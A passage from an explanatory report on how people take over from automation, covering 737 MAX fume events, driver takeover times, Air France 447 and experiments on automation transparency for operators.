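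FAA teams had disagreed about how much more to do. One wanted a temporary change to takeoff procedures for every MAX. Another, which had the final say, thought this would add to pilots' workload and might create new risks, so it relied on the existing checklist and a future design change. *FAA Followed Its Policy When Responding to Fume Events* (2026), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that the agency had followed its own rules but called for further assessment. AviationPros reported in *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* that a pilots' association had told the inspector general that some pilots might still not know about the device's effects. The FAA agreed to the audit's recommendations, which included notifying pilots and checking their training.

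Reading about smoke prepares pilots poorly for it. The New Orleans crew estimated that their cockpit filled within five seconds. The captain, experienced enough to check other pilots, said that discussing stress and surprise in a training room had not prepared him. NTSB's *Develop Realistic Scenario-Based Simulated Training for Smoke in the Cockpit Events* (2026) found that if airline training includes smoke at all, the instructor only announces that the cockpit is filling with it. The board tried out lenses that fit inside a mask and darken the pilot's view, and in May 2026 it asked the FAA to work with the industry to develop realistic training. The board has no trial showing that such practice makes crews faster, but a fact that pilots need while they can barely see their instruments belongs in training as well as in a manual.

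A design change would reduce what pilots have to know. Boeing and the engine's maker, CFM International, are developing software that detects when the device has operated and closes the valve automatically. At least some Airbus fleets already have software that does this, according to the Australian Federation of Air Pilots in *LEAP-1B Engine Aviation Propulsion (LEAP-1B) Engine Load Reduction Device (LRD) update*. In June 2025, Aviation Week expected the MAX version in the first quarter of 2026. By April 2026, the inspector general expected it to be completed sometime that year and installed on all affected aircraft by mid-2028.

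In late 2026, many MAX crews therefore still depend on recognising the situation and using the right checklist. For about the next year and a half, a pilot may fly an aircraft with the new software one day and one without it the next, and the smoke will look the same at first in both. The installed version belongs in the manuals and training if knowing it would change how urgently the pilot acts. It is safer to teach the same immediate response for every aircraft, so that pilots don't have to remember which version they are flying.

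## How quickly can a person take over from automation?

When a self-driving car signals its driver to take over, the driver usually makes a first deliberate steering or braking movement within two to four seconds. Pilots who get no such signal, or who have to work out what has gone wrong, may need minutes, and some crews have crashed before they understood the problem. The times differ so much because using the controls is only the last of four stages in a successful override, after noticing that something is wrong, understanding it and deciding what to do.

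The accidents in earlier sections show what lengthens each stage. The Royal Majesty's officers went about 33 hours without noticing their error, because the display barely changed and the alarm they relied on did not sound. The Lion Air 043 crew noticed the problem at once but took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand it. Deciding takes longer when several checklists seem to apply, or when the crew must abandon a nearly complete landing. Acting takes longer when the automation works against the operator, as the autothrottle did at Amsterdam, or when the remaining control is slow and heavy, like the 737's trim wheels.

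People don't always go through the stages in order. The Lion Air crew started pulling on the control column within the three seconds Boeing had assumed, long before they understood why they had to.

### Why automation makes taking over harder

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make taking over harder. Designers often automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then leave operators the parts they could not automate. Operators are left with the hardest work, including taking over when something breaks, but without the daily practice that would have prepared them for it.

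Her main examples came from process plants, where automatic controllers keep an industrial process steady. An experienced operator moves the plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions. A beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots the other way. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the controllers may perform like a beginner when taking over, even though emergencies require more skill than usual. If the plant then behaves oddly, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is the original fault or their own clumsy correction.

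Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on staff who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience.

Operators also need a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over immediately must decide what to do without that picture.

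Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. A cockpit is usually busier, so the figure may not apply exactly there. She added that making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The Royal Majesty's officers did this twelve years later. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

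She concluded from this that the response must be automatic if a fault becomes dangerous within seconds. If the operator can safely leave the process alone for several minutes, they have time to work out what is happening. For cases in between, operators need responses that they have practised on a realistic simulator until they hardly have to think. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice at work. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her idea to the field of human factors, whose usual remedies include training, procedures and more automation.

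### Experiments on operators who only watch

Bainbridge's paper was mostly argument, but in 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of it on people who were out of the loop, meaning they had been watching the automation instead of doing the task. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that gives advice by applying stored rules. When the program failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide. How much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

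Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a change from active to passive processing. People apparently take in less when they watch a decision being made than when they make it themselves. Skill loss is a less likely explanation because the participants had not spent years away from a job they once did by hand.

Endsley and David Kaber later studied which part of a task people should keep. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people did a simulated control task with different parts automated. Letting the computer carry out the chosen actions helped most while the automation worked, but made recovery worse after it failed. Letting the computer choose the action was associated with higher situation awareness and lower workload. Automation therefore doesn't always reduce awareness, and the effect depends on which part of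 the task it takes over.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

The "degree of automation" is how much of a task the machine does. A machine with a low degree might gather or analyse information, while one with a high degree might choose an action and carry it out. Many researchers expect more automation to improve results when it works and worsen them when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

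Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the idea in 2014 with a meta-analysis, which statistically combined 18 earlier experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the results and calculated how closely the ranking followed the degree of automation. A score of +1 means the measured result rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

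| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages fit the expected trade-off, but the individual experiments had mixed results. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments, rose in two and showed no effect in four. The scores are also based only on the order of the results, so a designer can't use them to estimate how many seconds an operator will lose.

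The trade-off looked much steeper in experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, with a score of −0.90 for performance after a failure. Only two of the six experiments in that comparison seem to have measured performance after a failure, so this is weak support for a design rule.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning objected that these experiments provided little evidence about professionals. Only four of the 18 had used anyone but students. One of those four gave military staff a task outside their expertise, and another found no effect on any measure among air traffic controllers. Jamieson and Skraaning, who also co-wrote the nuclear transparency report cited in the first section, wrote that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies, models of this kind had rarely predicted how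 operators would perform.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports a direct test of such trade-offs. Licensed nuclear crews worked through realistic procedures in a full control-room simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

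Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections:

- The fault was a valve that failed to close. The computer support kept working, so the crews never had to manage without it.
- The awareness test asked operators how important various plant readings were. A person can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
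- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine and failure.

The objection about the valve is weaker than it looks, because operators have to handle automation that works as programmed as well as automation that breaks down. At Amsterdam and in the 737 MAX crashes, the automation also did what its designers had programmed, but it was responding to a faulty sensor. The objections about the awareness test and the number of crews are harder to answer. Jamieson and Skraaning responded that a null result is still informative, and that they suspect the effects outside the laboratory are trivially small. But every scenario involved a valve that stayed open, so after the first one the crews were probably watching for another.

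Neither side has shown how much time a licensed operator loses when highly reliable automation fails for the first time in years. The student experiments make it likely that watching automation slows people down when they have to take over, but they are weak evidence of how much it slows a nuclear crew or a pilot.

### How long drivers take

Far more measurements come from drivers. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself and the driver may read or watch a film, but must take over when asked. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually take to be a steering movement of more than two degrees or more than 10% on the brake pedal.

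Drivers take about the same time to get a hand to the wheel in most situations, probably because the movement is close to a reflex, so this time is a poor measure of whether they are ready. Takeover time varies much more. In one analysis of 520 cases, it averaged 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers fall toward the fast end, but a minority take much longer, and a car that allows only the average time will not give them long enough.

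Drivers of real cars took over faster, in about 1.14 seconds on average across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. They were probably testing the cars and watching the road, which would make them faster than someone watching a film.

These times don't show when a person is driving well, and researchers don't agree on how to measure that. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in use, from sideways acceleration to heart rate. The time budgets researchers recommend give an indirect indication. A time budget is how long the car has, at its present speed, before it reaches the place it can't handle. In ten studies, drivers took 2.65 seconds to make their first input, and the recommended budgets left an average of six seconds after that. This suggests that drivers need more than twice as long to finish taking over safely as they do to begin.

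A fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one. In one experiment, drivers given five seconds to take over responded in 2.10 seconds on average, compared with 2.89 seconds for those given seven, but drivers under time pressure tend to overreact. Giving drivers a very long time can also cause problems, because they may take an early request for a false alarm.

These figures all depend on the car alerting the driver to take over. If it doesn't, the driver has to notice the danger unaided, and people who trust the automation may be slow to do so. *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* (Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with highly but not perfectly reliable automation in which 28% of the drivers crashed, mainly because they trusted the car. But in a ship simulator, the trainee officer who trusted the autopilot most was the quickest to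 recognise that it had failed.

### A seven-second budget

Drivers in these experiments often have seven seconds to take over. Suppose a driver is watching a film at 120 km/h when the car reports an obstacle seven seconds ahead, about 233 metres away. Researchers can't directly measure how long the driver takes to understand the situation or decide what to do, but some results in the review by Liang and colleagues allow a rough estimate by subtraction.

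Drivers watching a film in light traffic took 1.88 seconds to make their first input when the warning combined a visual signal with a vibration, and 2.42 seconds when it was only visual. The type of warning should mainly affect how quickly drivers notice it, so the visual-only warning delayed noticing by about half a second. In a separate experiment, young drivers took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Heavier traffic shouldn't make drivers slower to hear a warning or move their hands, so they probably spent the extra 0.94 seconds understanding the situation and deciding where to steer. In a third experiment, drivers needed at least four seconds after their first input to keep collisions down to the level the researchers had set.

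| Stage | Seconds used | Seconds left of seven |
|---|---|---|
| All stages up to the first input, in the easiest case | 1.88 | 5.12 |
| Extra noticing time, with a visual warning only | 0.54 | 4.58 |
| Extra time to understand and decide, in heavy traffic | 0.94 | 3.64 |
| Acting, from the first input to a safe manoeuvre | 4.00 | −0.36 |

The average driver in this example is too late by about a third of a second, or 12 metres. A driver one standard deviation slower in heavy traffic would be about a second and a half too late. These numbers come from different drivers in different experiments, so they are better for illustrating the method than for predicting a real takeover.

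The driver can also gain time by braking at the first warning, because the time budget is based on a constant speed. If nobody is close behind, the driver can brake before deciding which lane is free. An aircraft can't pull over, but pilots can similarly gain time to think when it is safe to hold a steady course.

### When pilots are surprised

Pilots don't always diagnose a problem before dealing with it. In *Beyond Automation Surprises*, Nikolic and Sarter (2005) had twelve Boeing 747-400 pilots each fly a one-hour simulated flight with a second pilot who was working for the experimenters. The flight included events chosen to test the pilots' knowledge of the automation. Overall, the pilots completed the flight successfully, but they seldom tried to find out why the aircraft had left its intended path, partly because they lacked the knowledge and partly because time was short.

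Skipping the diagnosis can be reasonable, since a pilot can often correct a flight path without knowing why it went wrong. The delay in noticing was the more serious problem. Nikolic and Sarter found that poor feedback from the automation delayed detection, so the disturbances grew worse before anyone dealt with them.

Surprise can also interfere with a response that pilots already know. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Annemarie Landman and colleagues, airline pilots had more trouble following the steps to recover from a stall when it surprised them than when they expected it. Training in which pilots know what is coming may therefore make them look better prepared than they are.

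### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board when ice crystals apparently blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were in charge. The autopilot disconnected because the speed readings were no longer reliable, and the co-pilots had to fly manually. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing everyone on board.

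The co-pilots noticed the handover immediately. One announced he had the controls, and within seconds the other said they had lost the airspeed readings. The procedure they needed next, for unreliable airspeed, was simple. Pilots set a nose angle and engine power known to keep the aircraft flying safely, then troubleshoot the instruments.

Instead the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed nearly 3,000 feet and lost speed. An A330 normally has envelope protection, software that keeps the aircraft within set limits and would have prevented a stall, but the loss of reliable speed readings had switched off the stall protection. About 45 seconds after the handover, a stall warning began and continued for almost a minute, and neither co-pilot mentioned it.

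The speed readings recovered within about a minute of the handover, but by then the aircraft was entering a stall. The captain came back roughly half a minute later and had to work out what was happening from instruments that seemed to make no sense. At about that time the stall warning stopped, even though the stall was getting worse, because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings. When the pilot later lowered the nose, correctly, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A pilot who didn't know this rule could easily conclude that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

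France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in 2012 that the crew of Air France Flight 447 never understood that the plane was in a stall and so never tried to recover. Papadimitriou and colleagues list the crash among accidents linked to operators misunderstanding automation or trusting it too much. Misunderstanding fits this crash better than excessive trust, since the autopilot had already disconnected and an alert had sounded to notify the crew.

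A slower first response might have helped the co-pilots, because the aircraft was in level flight at the handover and needed only small corrections. The BEA also found that neither had practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They had had little chance to learn this on ordinary flights either, because the autopilot normally flies the aircraft at that height.

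## Does showing operators more of the automation's working help them?

Showing operators more of what the automation is doing, and why, often helps them judge its advice. The benefit is inconsistent, and adding still more information has sometimes cancelled it. Researchers know much less about whether this information helps operators override a system that is already doing the wrong thing, because most experiments only asked people to accept or reject a suggestion.

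### Norman's argument for better feedback

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that accidents in highly automated systems were due to poor feedback rather than too much automation, which many people blamed in the 1980s. The equipment worked well in normal conditions but gave the crew little sign of how hard it was working, so they were unprepared when it reached its limits.

In 1985, an engine on the right wing of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power, which would have turned the aircraft to the right. The autopilot compensated until it no longer could. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control.

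A luckier crew had fuel leaking from one wing while the autopilot kept the aircraft level, according to the captain's 1987 report to NASA's incident-reporting system. The flight engineer noticed that one tank was emptying although he was feeding all the engines from another. The captain saw only then that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft, which was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, started to roll.

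Norman imagines the same flights with the first officer flying by hand in place of the autopilot. The captain is not flying the plane in either case. But a first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would have learned of the problem in time to deal with it.

However, people don't always speak up. The captain of Lion Air 610 handed over control without mentioning that he had been trimming almost continuously. Norman describes a 1979 commuter crash in which the first officer didn't realise the captain was incapacitated, because this captain rarely answered him anyway. These cases support Norman's claim that missing feedback is dangerous with or without automation, but they also make a human crew a less reliable model for designers to copy.

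Norman thinks designers leave feedback out mainly because the automation works without it. An engineer building a device to keep an aircraft level has finished the job once the aircraft stays level.

Making the information available isn't enough either. On both flights the autopilot turned the control wheel, so the evidence was in front of the pilots. When Norman took part in an informal NASA simulator re-enactment of the fuel leak, the flight engineer didn't notice the wheel's position, even though he had read the incident report.

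Norman wanted automation to give continual feedback, more like conversation among a crew, but admitted that nobody knew how to build it. He didn't want more alarms, since crews already had too many that went off whenever a single reading crossed a threshold. A programmer could easily add a warning for unusual steering corrections, but the next incident would involve a different system. He concluded that designers should make automation either simpler or intelligent enough to give feedback on its own work.

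Human factors researchers have a general design principle for this, often called observability or transparency. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) say roughly that operators should be able to see the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities and effects directly on their displays and controls. The idea is older than Norman's paper. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) trace it to a 1978 warning by Thomas Sheridan and colleagues against "black box" automation.

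### The three-level transparency model

A designer can't work out from the principle alone what to put on a particular screen. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory tried to provide that guidance with the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. An agent here is a robot or program that acts or gives advice with some independence. The model applies Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to what the operator knows about the agent.

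*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, describes how researchers implemented the levels in displays. The examples below come from a display for directing uncrewed vehicles.

| Level | What the operator sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goal and proposed action | A plan to search a certain area for a boat |
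| 2 | Its reasons and the limits it is working under | Text and a wheel of coloured wedges for factors such as speed and coverage |
| 3 | The outcome it predicts, and how uncertain that is | A faded wedge and vehicle icon, with a note that fog may affect speed |

The three levels correspond closely to Earl Wiener's three questions about what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. The levels don't clearly cover the last two items on the first section's list: how the automation will respond to the operator's action, and what else stops when the operator stops it. A display could show a 737 pilot that the autothrottle is on, that its target is takeoff thrust, and that the aircraft will reach flying speed. The pilot might still not know that the levers will move forward again after he or she pulls them back and releases them.

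Joseph Lyons's earlier model of robot transparency comes closer. He thought operators should know when a robot could override a human instruction and where it gets its data. For instance, an operator who knows that a robot relies on ground sensors can work out what will go wrong if those sensors fail. The Turkish Airlines crew at Amsterdam lacked this kind of knowledge about their autothrottle.

Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not all three levels. In 2017 Bhaskara noted that nobody had tested this.

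### Better decisions about uncrewed vehicles

In 2016, Mercado and colleagues published one of the most encouraging experiments. Participants directed uncrewed vehicles on simulated missions. For each decision, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as the alternative. Participants chose between them using the agent's display, messages about the situation, and what their commander wanted. Bhaskara gives the results for the two fuller displays and their gains over the simplest one, so the simplest display's results can be calculated from those figures.

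| Display | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Rejecting bad advice is closer to an override than accepting good advice is. When participants saw only the plan, they rejected little more than half of the bad recommendations. Seeing the reasons helped with both decisions, while the note about uncertainty helped mostly with rejecting bad advice. Participants took no longer to decide and did not report a higher workload. But even with the full display, they accepted about one in five bad recommendations.

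The experiment favored transparency in one way: the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Operators can't count on that in practice. In the 737 MAX crashes, MCAS pushed the nose down because a failed sensor falsely indicated a dangerously high angle of attack. A display of why MCAS was acting would have shown that false reading, and a pilot who believed it might have let MCAS continue. To help, the display would also have had to show that the other sensor gave a different reading.

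### When more information stopped helping

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, report two experiments in which participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles. They also watched camera views for threats and answered messages. When the convoy approached a possible hazard, an agent suggested a different route, and the participant either accepted or kept to the original one. The suggestions were right only 66% of the time. The researchers gave each participant one of three versions of the agent's message:

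- the suggestion by itself
- the suggestion and a reason, such as dense fog
- the suggestion, the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour

Sixty people aged 18 to 32 completed the first experiment. Those who saw the reason for a suggestion accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw only the suggestion. This benefit disappeared when participants also saw how old the hazard report was. Wright and colleagues think the extra detail was ambiguous, since fog reported an hour ago might have cleared. Participants could check whether the hazard was real, because a commander also sent messages telling them.

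In the second experiment, the map showed hazards on both the suggested route and the original one. Showing the agent's reasons now made little difference to how readily people accepted wrong suggestions, perhaps because they could judge the routes for themselves. Participants decided faster and performed worse when shown the age of the report, so this information again seemed to do harm.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which display was best. In the first experiment, according to Bhaskara, the group that saw a reason without its age made the fewest wrong acceptances. Yet this group rated the system less usable than the other two groups did, and trusted it less than the group with the most information did.

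Two other experiments in Bhaskara's review showed a similar pattern. In a 2015 experiment by Wright and colleagues, people planned routes for a team of soldiers and a robot. They used less fuel when they saw the reasons behind the suggested routes, but some of that saving disappeared when the display also predicted how much fuel each route would use. In a 2016 experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, participants watched a robot travelling with a squad and answered questions when the simulation paused. Displaying predictions improved their understanding of the robot and their ability to anticipate what would happen. When the display also showed uncertainty, they no longer did reliably better than people with simpler displays.

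Uncertainty information helped in Mercado's experiment but not in Selkowitz's. Skraaning and colleagues see such results as a reason to doubt the SAT model. Researchers have displayed different information to represent the same level of the model, sometimes even within one laboratory. After the level that gave reasons, Mercado's experiment added uncertainty, Selkowitz's added predictions and Wright's added the age of a report. When a display fails to help, researchers can't tell whether the model is wrong or was applied badly.

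Skraaning and colleagues also found that few of the experiments had measured situation awareness, which the model is named after, and that any effects on it were weak. This is a strong objection to using the model as a design guide, but a weaker one to transparency in general, because Mercado's participants did make better decisions.

### Nuclear crews and Army aviators

Most participants in these experiments were not professionals doing their own jobs. Skraaning and Jamieson's three experiments are valuable because they used licensed nuclear crews in simulators that reproduced a whole plant.

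In the first two experiments, the displays showed the working of automation that belonged to individual parts of the plant, including controllers, protection functions and interlocks, which block an action until it is safe. The crews performed better with this information. In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures and the crews followed it on dedicated displays, but their performance did not improve.

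One possible explanation is that component automation raises narrower questions. When a pump won't start, the operator wants to know why, and an indicator can show that an interlock is blocking it. Automation that runs a procedure takes many steps, each with its own reasons, so the operator has much more to follow. Putting this information on a separate display may also have made it harder to use. The experiments don't show whether the kind of automation or the kind of display mattered more.

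Skraaning and colleagues also cite a 2009 control-room experiment as evidence that showing operators too much can overload and distract them from their main tasks. They and Jamieson therefore advise caution about extending the principle to automation that acts like an agent. The same caution probably applies to an airliner's flight management system, which carries out many steps in sequence. The link between one altimeter and the autothrottle is more like the component automation in the first two experiments, so it is a better candidate for a simple display.

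The results of the US Army study by Vogl and colleagues seem much more negative at first. Twenty-four Army aviators, with an average of about 2,600 flight hours, did four tasks at once on a computer: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel. The automation could take over any of these tasks when a model estimated that the aviator's workload was too high.

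Each aviator did four ten-minute sessions. In two, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would step in, and let the aviator adjust how it made its decisions. In two sessions the automation only suggested taking over or giving back a task, while in the other two it transferred tasks without the aviator's approval.

The averages that Vogl and colleagues published don't support most of their conclusions about the panel. They concluded that it raised workload, made aviators worse at multitasking and reduced their ability to understand the situation and predict what would happen. They recommend leaving such information off by default in demanding flight. The table below combines the sessions with and without consent.

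| Measure | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Workload as rated afterwards, out of 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Comprehension score, out of 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Projection score, out of 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

Comprehension was lower with the panel, as the researchers say, but projection and multitasking efficiency were considerably higher, and rated workload hardly changed. The researchers had negated the efficiency scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, and a misread sign could explain part of the contradiction. Until someone resolves it, the study is weak evidence against transparency.

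The questions also limit what the study can show about overriding automation. One of the projection questions was how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating. An aviator could answer that correctly without being able to predict anything the automation would do.

Asking the aviators for consent had a clearer effect on comprehension, which averaged 0.84 when they decided on each handover and 0.64 when the automation decided. Some of that difference may arise because one question was about which tasks had been automated, and people tend to remember their own choices.

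### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Showing operators more of the automation's working can make their decisions more accurate overall, but that doesn't necessarily mean better overrides. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment in which 131 students each completed 200 missions. In each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. A fuller display also showed how the adviser made its calculations, which conditions it considered and how it expected them to affect each vehicle. With this display, students made more accurate decisions in less time and reported a lower workload.

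Their overall accuracy depends on two separate abilities. Let *r* be the share of the advice that is right, *h* the share of right advice that people accept, and *c* the share of wrong advice that they reject. Then

*accuracy = r × h + (1 − r) × c*

Suppose the advice is right 75% of the time and a new display raises *h* from 80% to 88% but lowers *c* from 60% to 52%. Overall accuracy rises from 75% to 79%, although people now catch fewer of the automation's mistakes. The more reliable the automation, the less such a loss affects overall accuracy. If the advice is wrong once in a thousand times, *c* has almost no effect on overall accuracy, but it still determines how likely the operator is to catch the error when it happens.

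According to the 2024 paper, two earlier studies with the same kind of task found that fuller displays mostly helped people accept good advice, and made them more inclined to agree with the automation. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people rejected less of the bad advice when the display was more transparent. They may have taken a detailed explanation as a sign that the advice was sound, without checking it.

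People may check even less when they expect the automation to be right. In a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants knew before each set of missions how reliable the adviser would be. The fuller display helped them reject bad advice when they expected low reliability, but not when they expected high reliability. Cockpit automation is far more reliable than the automation in these experiments, so pilots may have even less reason to study the explanation. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman warned that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because the people supervising it learn to expect it to work.

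In the 2024 experiment, showing students the automated adviser's level of confidence had no overall benefit. About half of the students also saw whether the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When confidence was low, these students rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good advice.

Pilots did something similar in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on decisions about ice building up in flight. Those who saw the system's changing confidence were less likely to follow it blindly, but many disagreed with it whenever its confidence was low. That can be a sensible rule if an unnecessary override does little harm, but not if overriding is dangerous when the automation is right, such as switching off a working protection during a stall.

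Another possible remedy is to let operators choose how much they see. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this in two studies with a similar vehicle task. Participants asked for the fuller display on 41% of missions. They asked more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when the stakes were raised. They were no more accurate with the choice than when the display was always simple or always full.

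The full display did not improve accuracy in those two studies either, though it sped up decisions. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined the results with their earlier work on this task, they found that the full display improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust. This is fairly good evidence that the full display helps operators on this task.

Optional detail is also poorly suited to catching surprises, because the operator must suspect that something is wrong before calling it up. The Royal Majesty's officers thought their ship was on course, so they would have had no reason to check where its reported position came from.

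People also differ in how much they gain. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) suggests that people need good control of their attention to use the extra information well. Wright and colleagues found that individual differences mattered, especially in their second experiment. If attention control matters, a display that works for a rested volunteer may work less well for a tired crew dealing with several alarms, though none of these experiments tested that.

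### Why the reviews disagree

Three reviews have tried to summarise this research, and they differ in how they compared the experiments.

| Review | Experiments | Basis of comparison | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) | 17 | Type of task | Mostly favourable |
| Sargent and colleagues (2023) | 81 | Not specified, according to Rajabiyazdi | Favourable |
| Rajabiyazdi (2023) | 46, of which ten were combined | One type of information, shown or not shown | No reliable average gain |

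Van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload when people supervised agents or responded to their proposals. They described this pattern in words and did not calculate an average effect.

*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) covered many more experiments. The 2024 student paper cites both reviews as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload.

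Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, used stricter criteria, including only experiments that assigned conditions at random and made a comparison she had defined in advance. Of the 46 that qualified, 30 measured task performance, and she combined the results of ten of those 30. Each of the ten compared people who had one more type of information about the automation with people who did the same task without it.

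In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi expressed each of ten results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two conditions divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. She then averaged the results, allowing for the true effect to vary between experiments, and reported that they do not justify concluding that transparency improves performance on average. She also found no benefit in her own experiment, in which 24 chemical engineering students used a machine-learning aid.

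This does not show that transparency has no effect. If a display helps in one task and distracts people in another, the average effect can be close to zero even though both effects are real. The individual experiments largely fit this pattern.

The reviews also covered different outcomes. Rajabiyazdi combined only results for task performance, while van de Merwe and colleagues also considered situation awareness. An operator can understand a system better without performing better, especially if the task is easy or the operator has no useful way to respond.

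They also meant different things by "transparency". Rajabiyazdi looked at the effect of adding one type of information, while the fuller display in the 2024 student experiment added both reasons and predictions, which could help together even if neither helped much alone. Looking at one type at a time makes it easier to identify what caused an effect, but it leaves fewer experiments to average, so the result is less precise.

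None of the reviews settles what will happen in a cockpit. Only one of the ten experiments Rajabiyazdi reviewed involved a high level of skill. She had not yet checked whether researchers were more likely to publish favourable results, a bias that would make transparency look better than it is. Her work gives designers good reason not to assume that a new display will help, though the other two reviews make one worth trying. A designer whose task is much like Mercado's has more reason for optimism than one automating a nuclear procedure.

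### How many of these experiments tested an override?

None of the experiments above clearly tests an override. In Mercado's experiment, Wright's convoy experiments and the student experiments, people accepted or rejected advice before anything happened. Selkowitz's participants mainly watched. The Army aviators could switch the automation off in half of their sessions, but the researchers did not measure whether the aviators took over when it was making a mistake. In the other half, the aviators had no way to take a task back.

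The nuclear experiments may be an exception, because their crews could act on the simulated plant. But Skraaning and Jamieson's conclusion is about crews' overall performance, not specifically the occasions when they had to stop or reverse the automation.

Rejecting bad advice tests two of the four stages of an override described in the previous section, understanding and deciding. It hardly tests noticing, because each recommendation prompts the participant to make a decision, and it hardly tests acting, because a click is enough. An advisory system also waits for an answer, whereas the autothrottle at Amsterdam kept the engines at idle until somebody intervened.

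A redesigned mode display would first have to help pilots notice what it shows. A good test could build on the 747-400 experiment, in which most pilots missed a planned descent. Half of the pilots could see the existing abbreviation, and the other half a display that also warned that the aircraft would stay level past the planned descent point. Eye tracking would show how many pilots looked at each display, but the more important result would be how many selected the right mode before the descent was due.

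## What makes an override work, and who should have final authority?

An operator can know that the automation is wrong and still have trouble stopping it. On three Airbus flights, the pilots resisted the automation within seconds. On the first, their resistance helped cause a crash. On the second, it had no effect for about two seconds. The third crew held the aircraft level by hand for most of an hour before they found the right switch. These flights are good evidence about how to design an override, but weaker evidence about whether the pilot or the software should have the final say, because the automation was doing the wrong thing on all three.

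### What Billings and US law require

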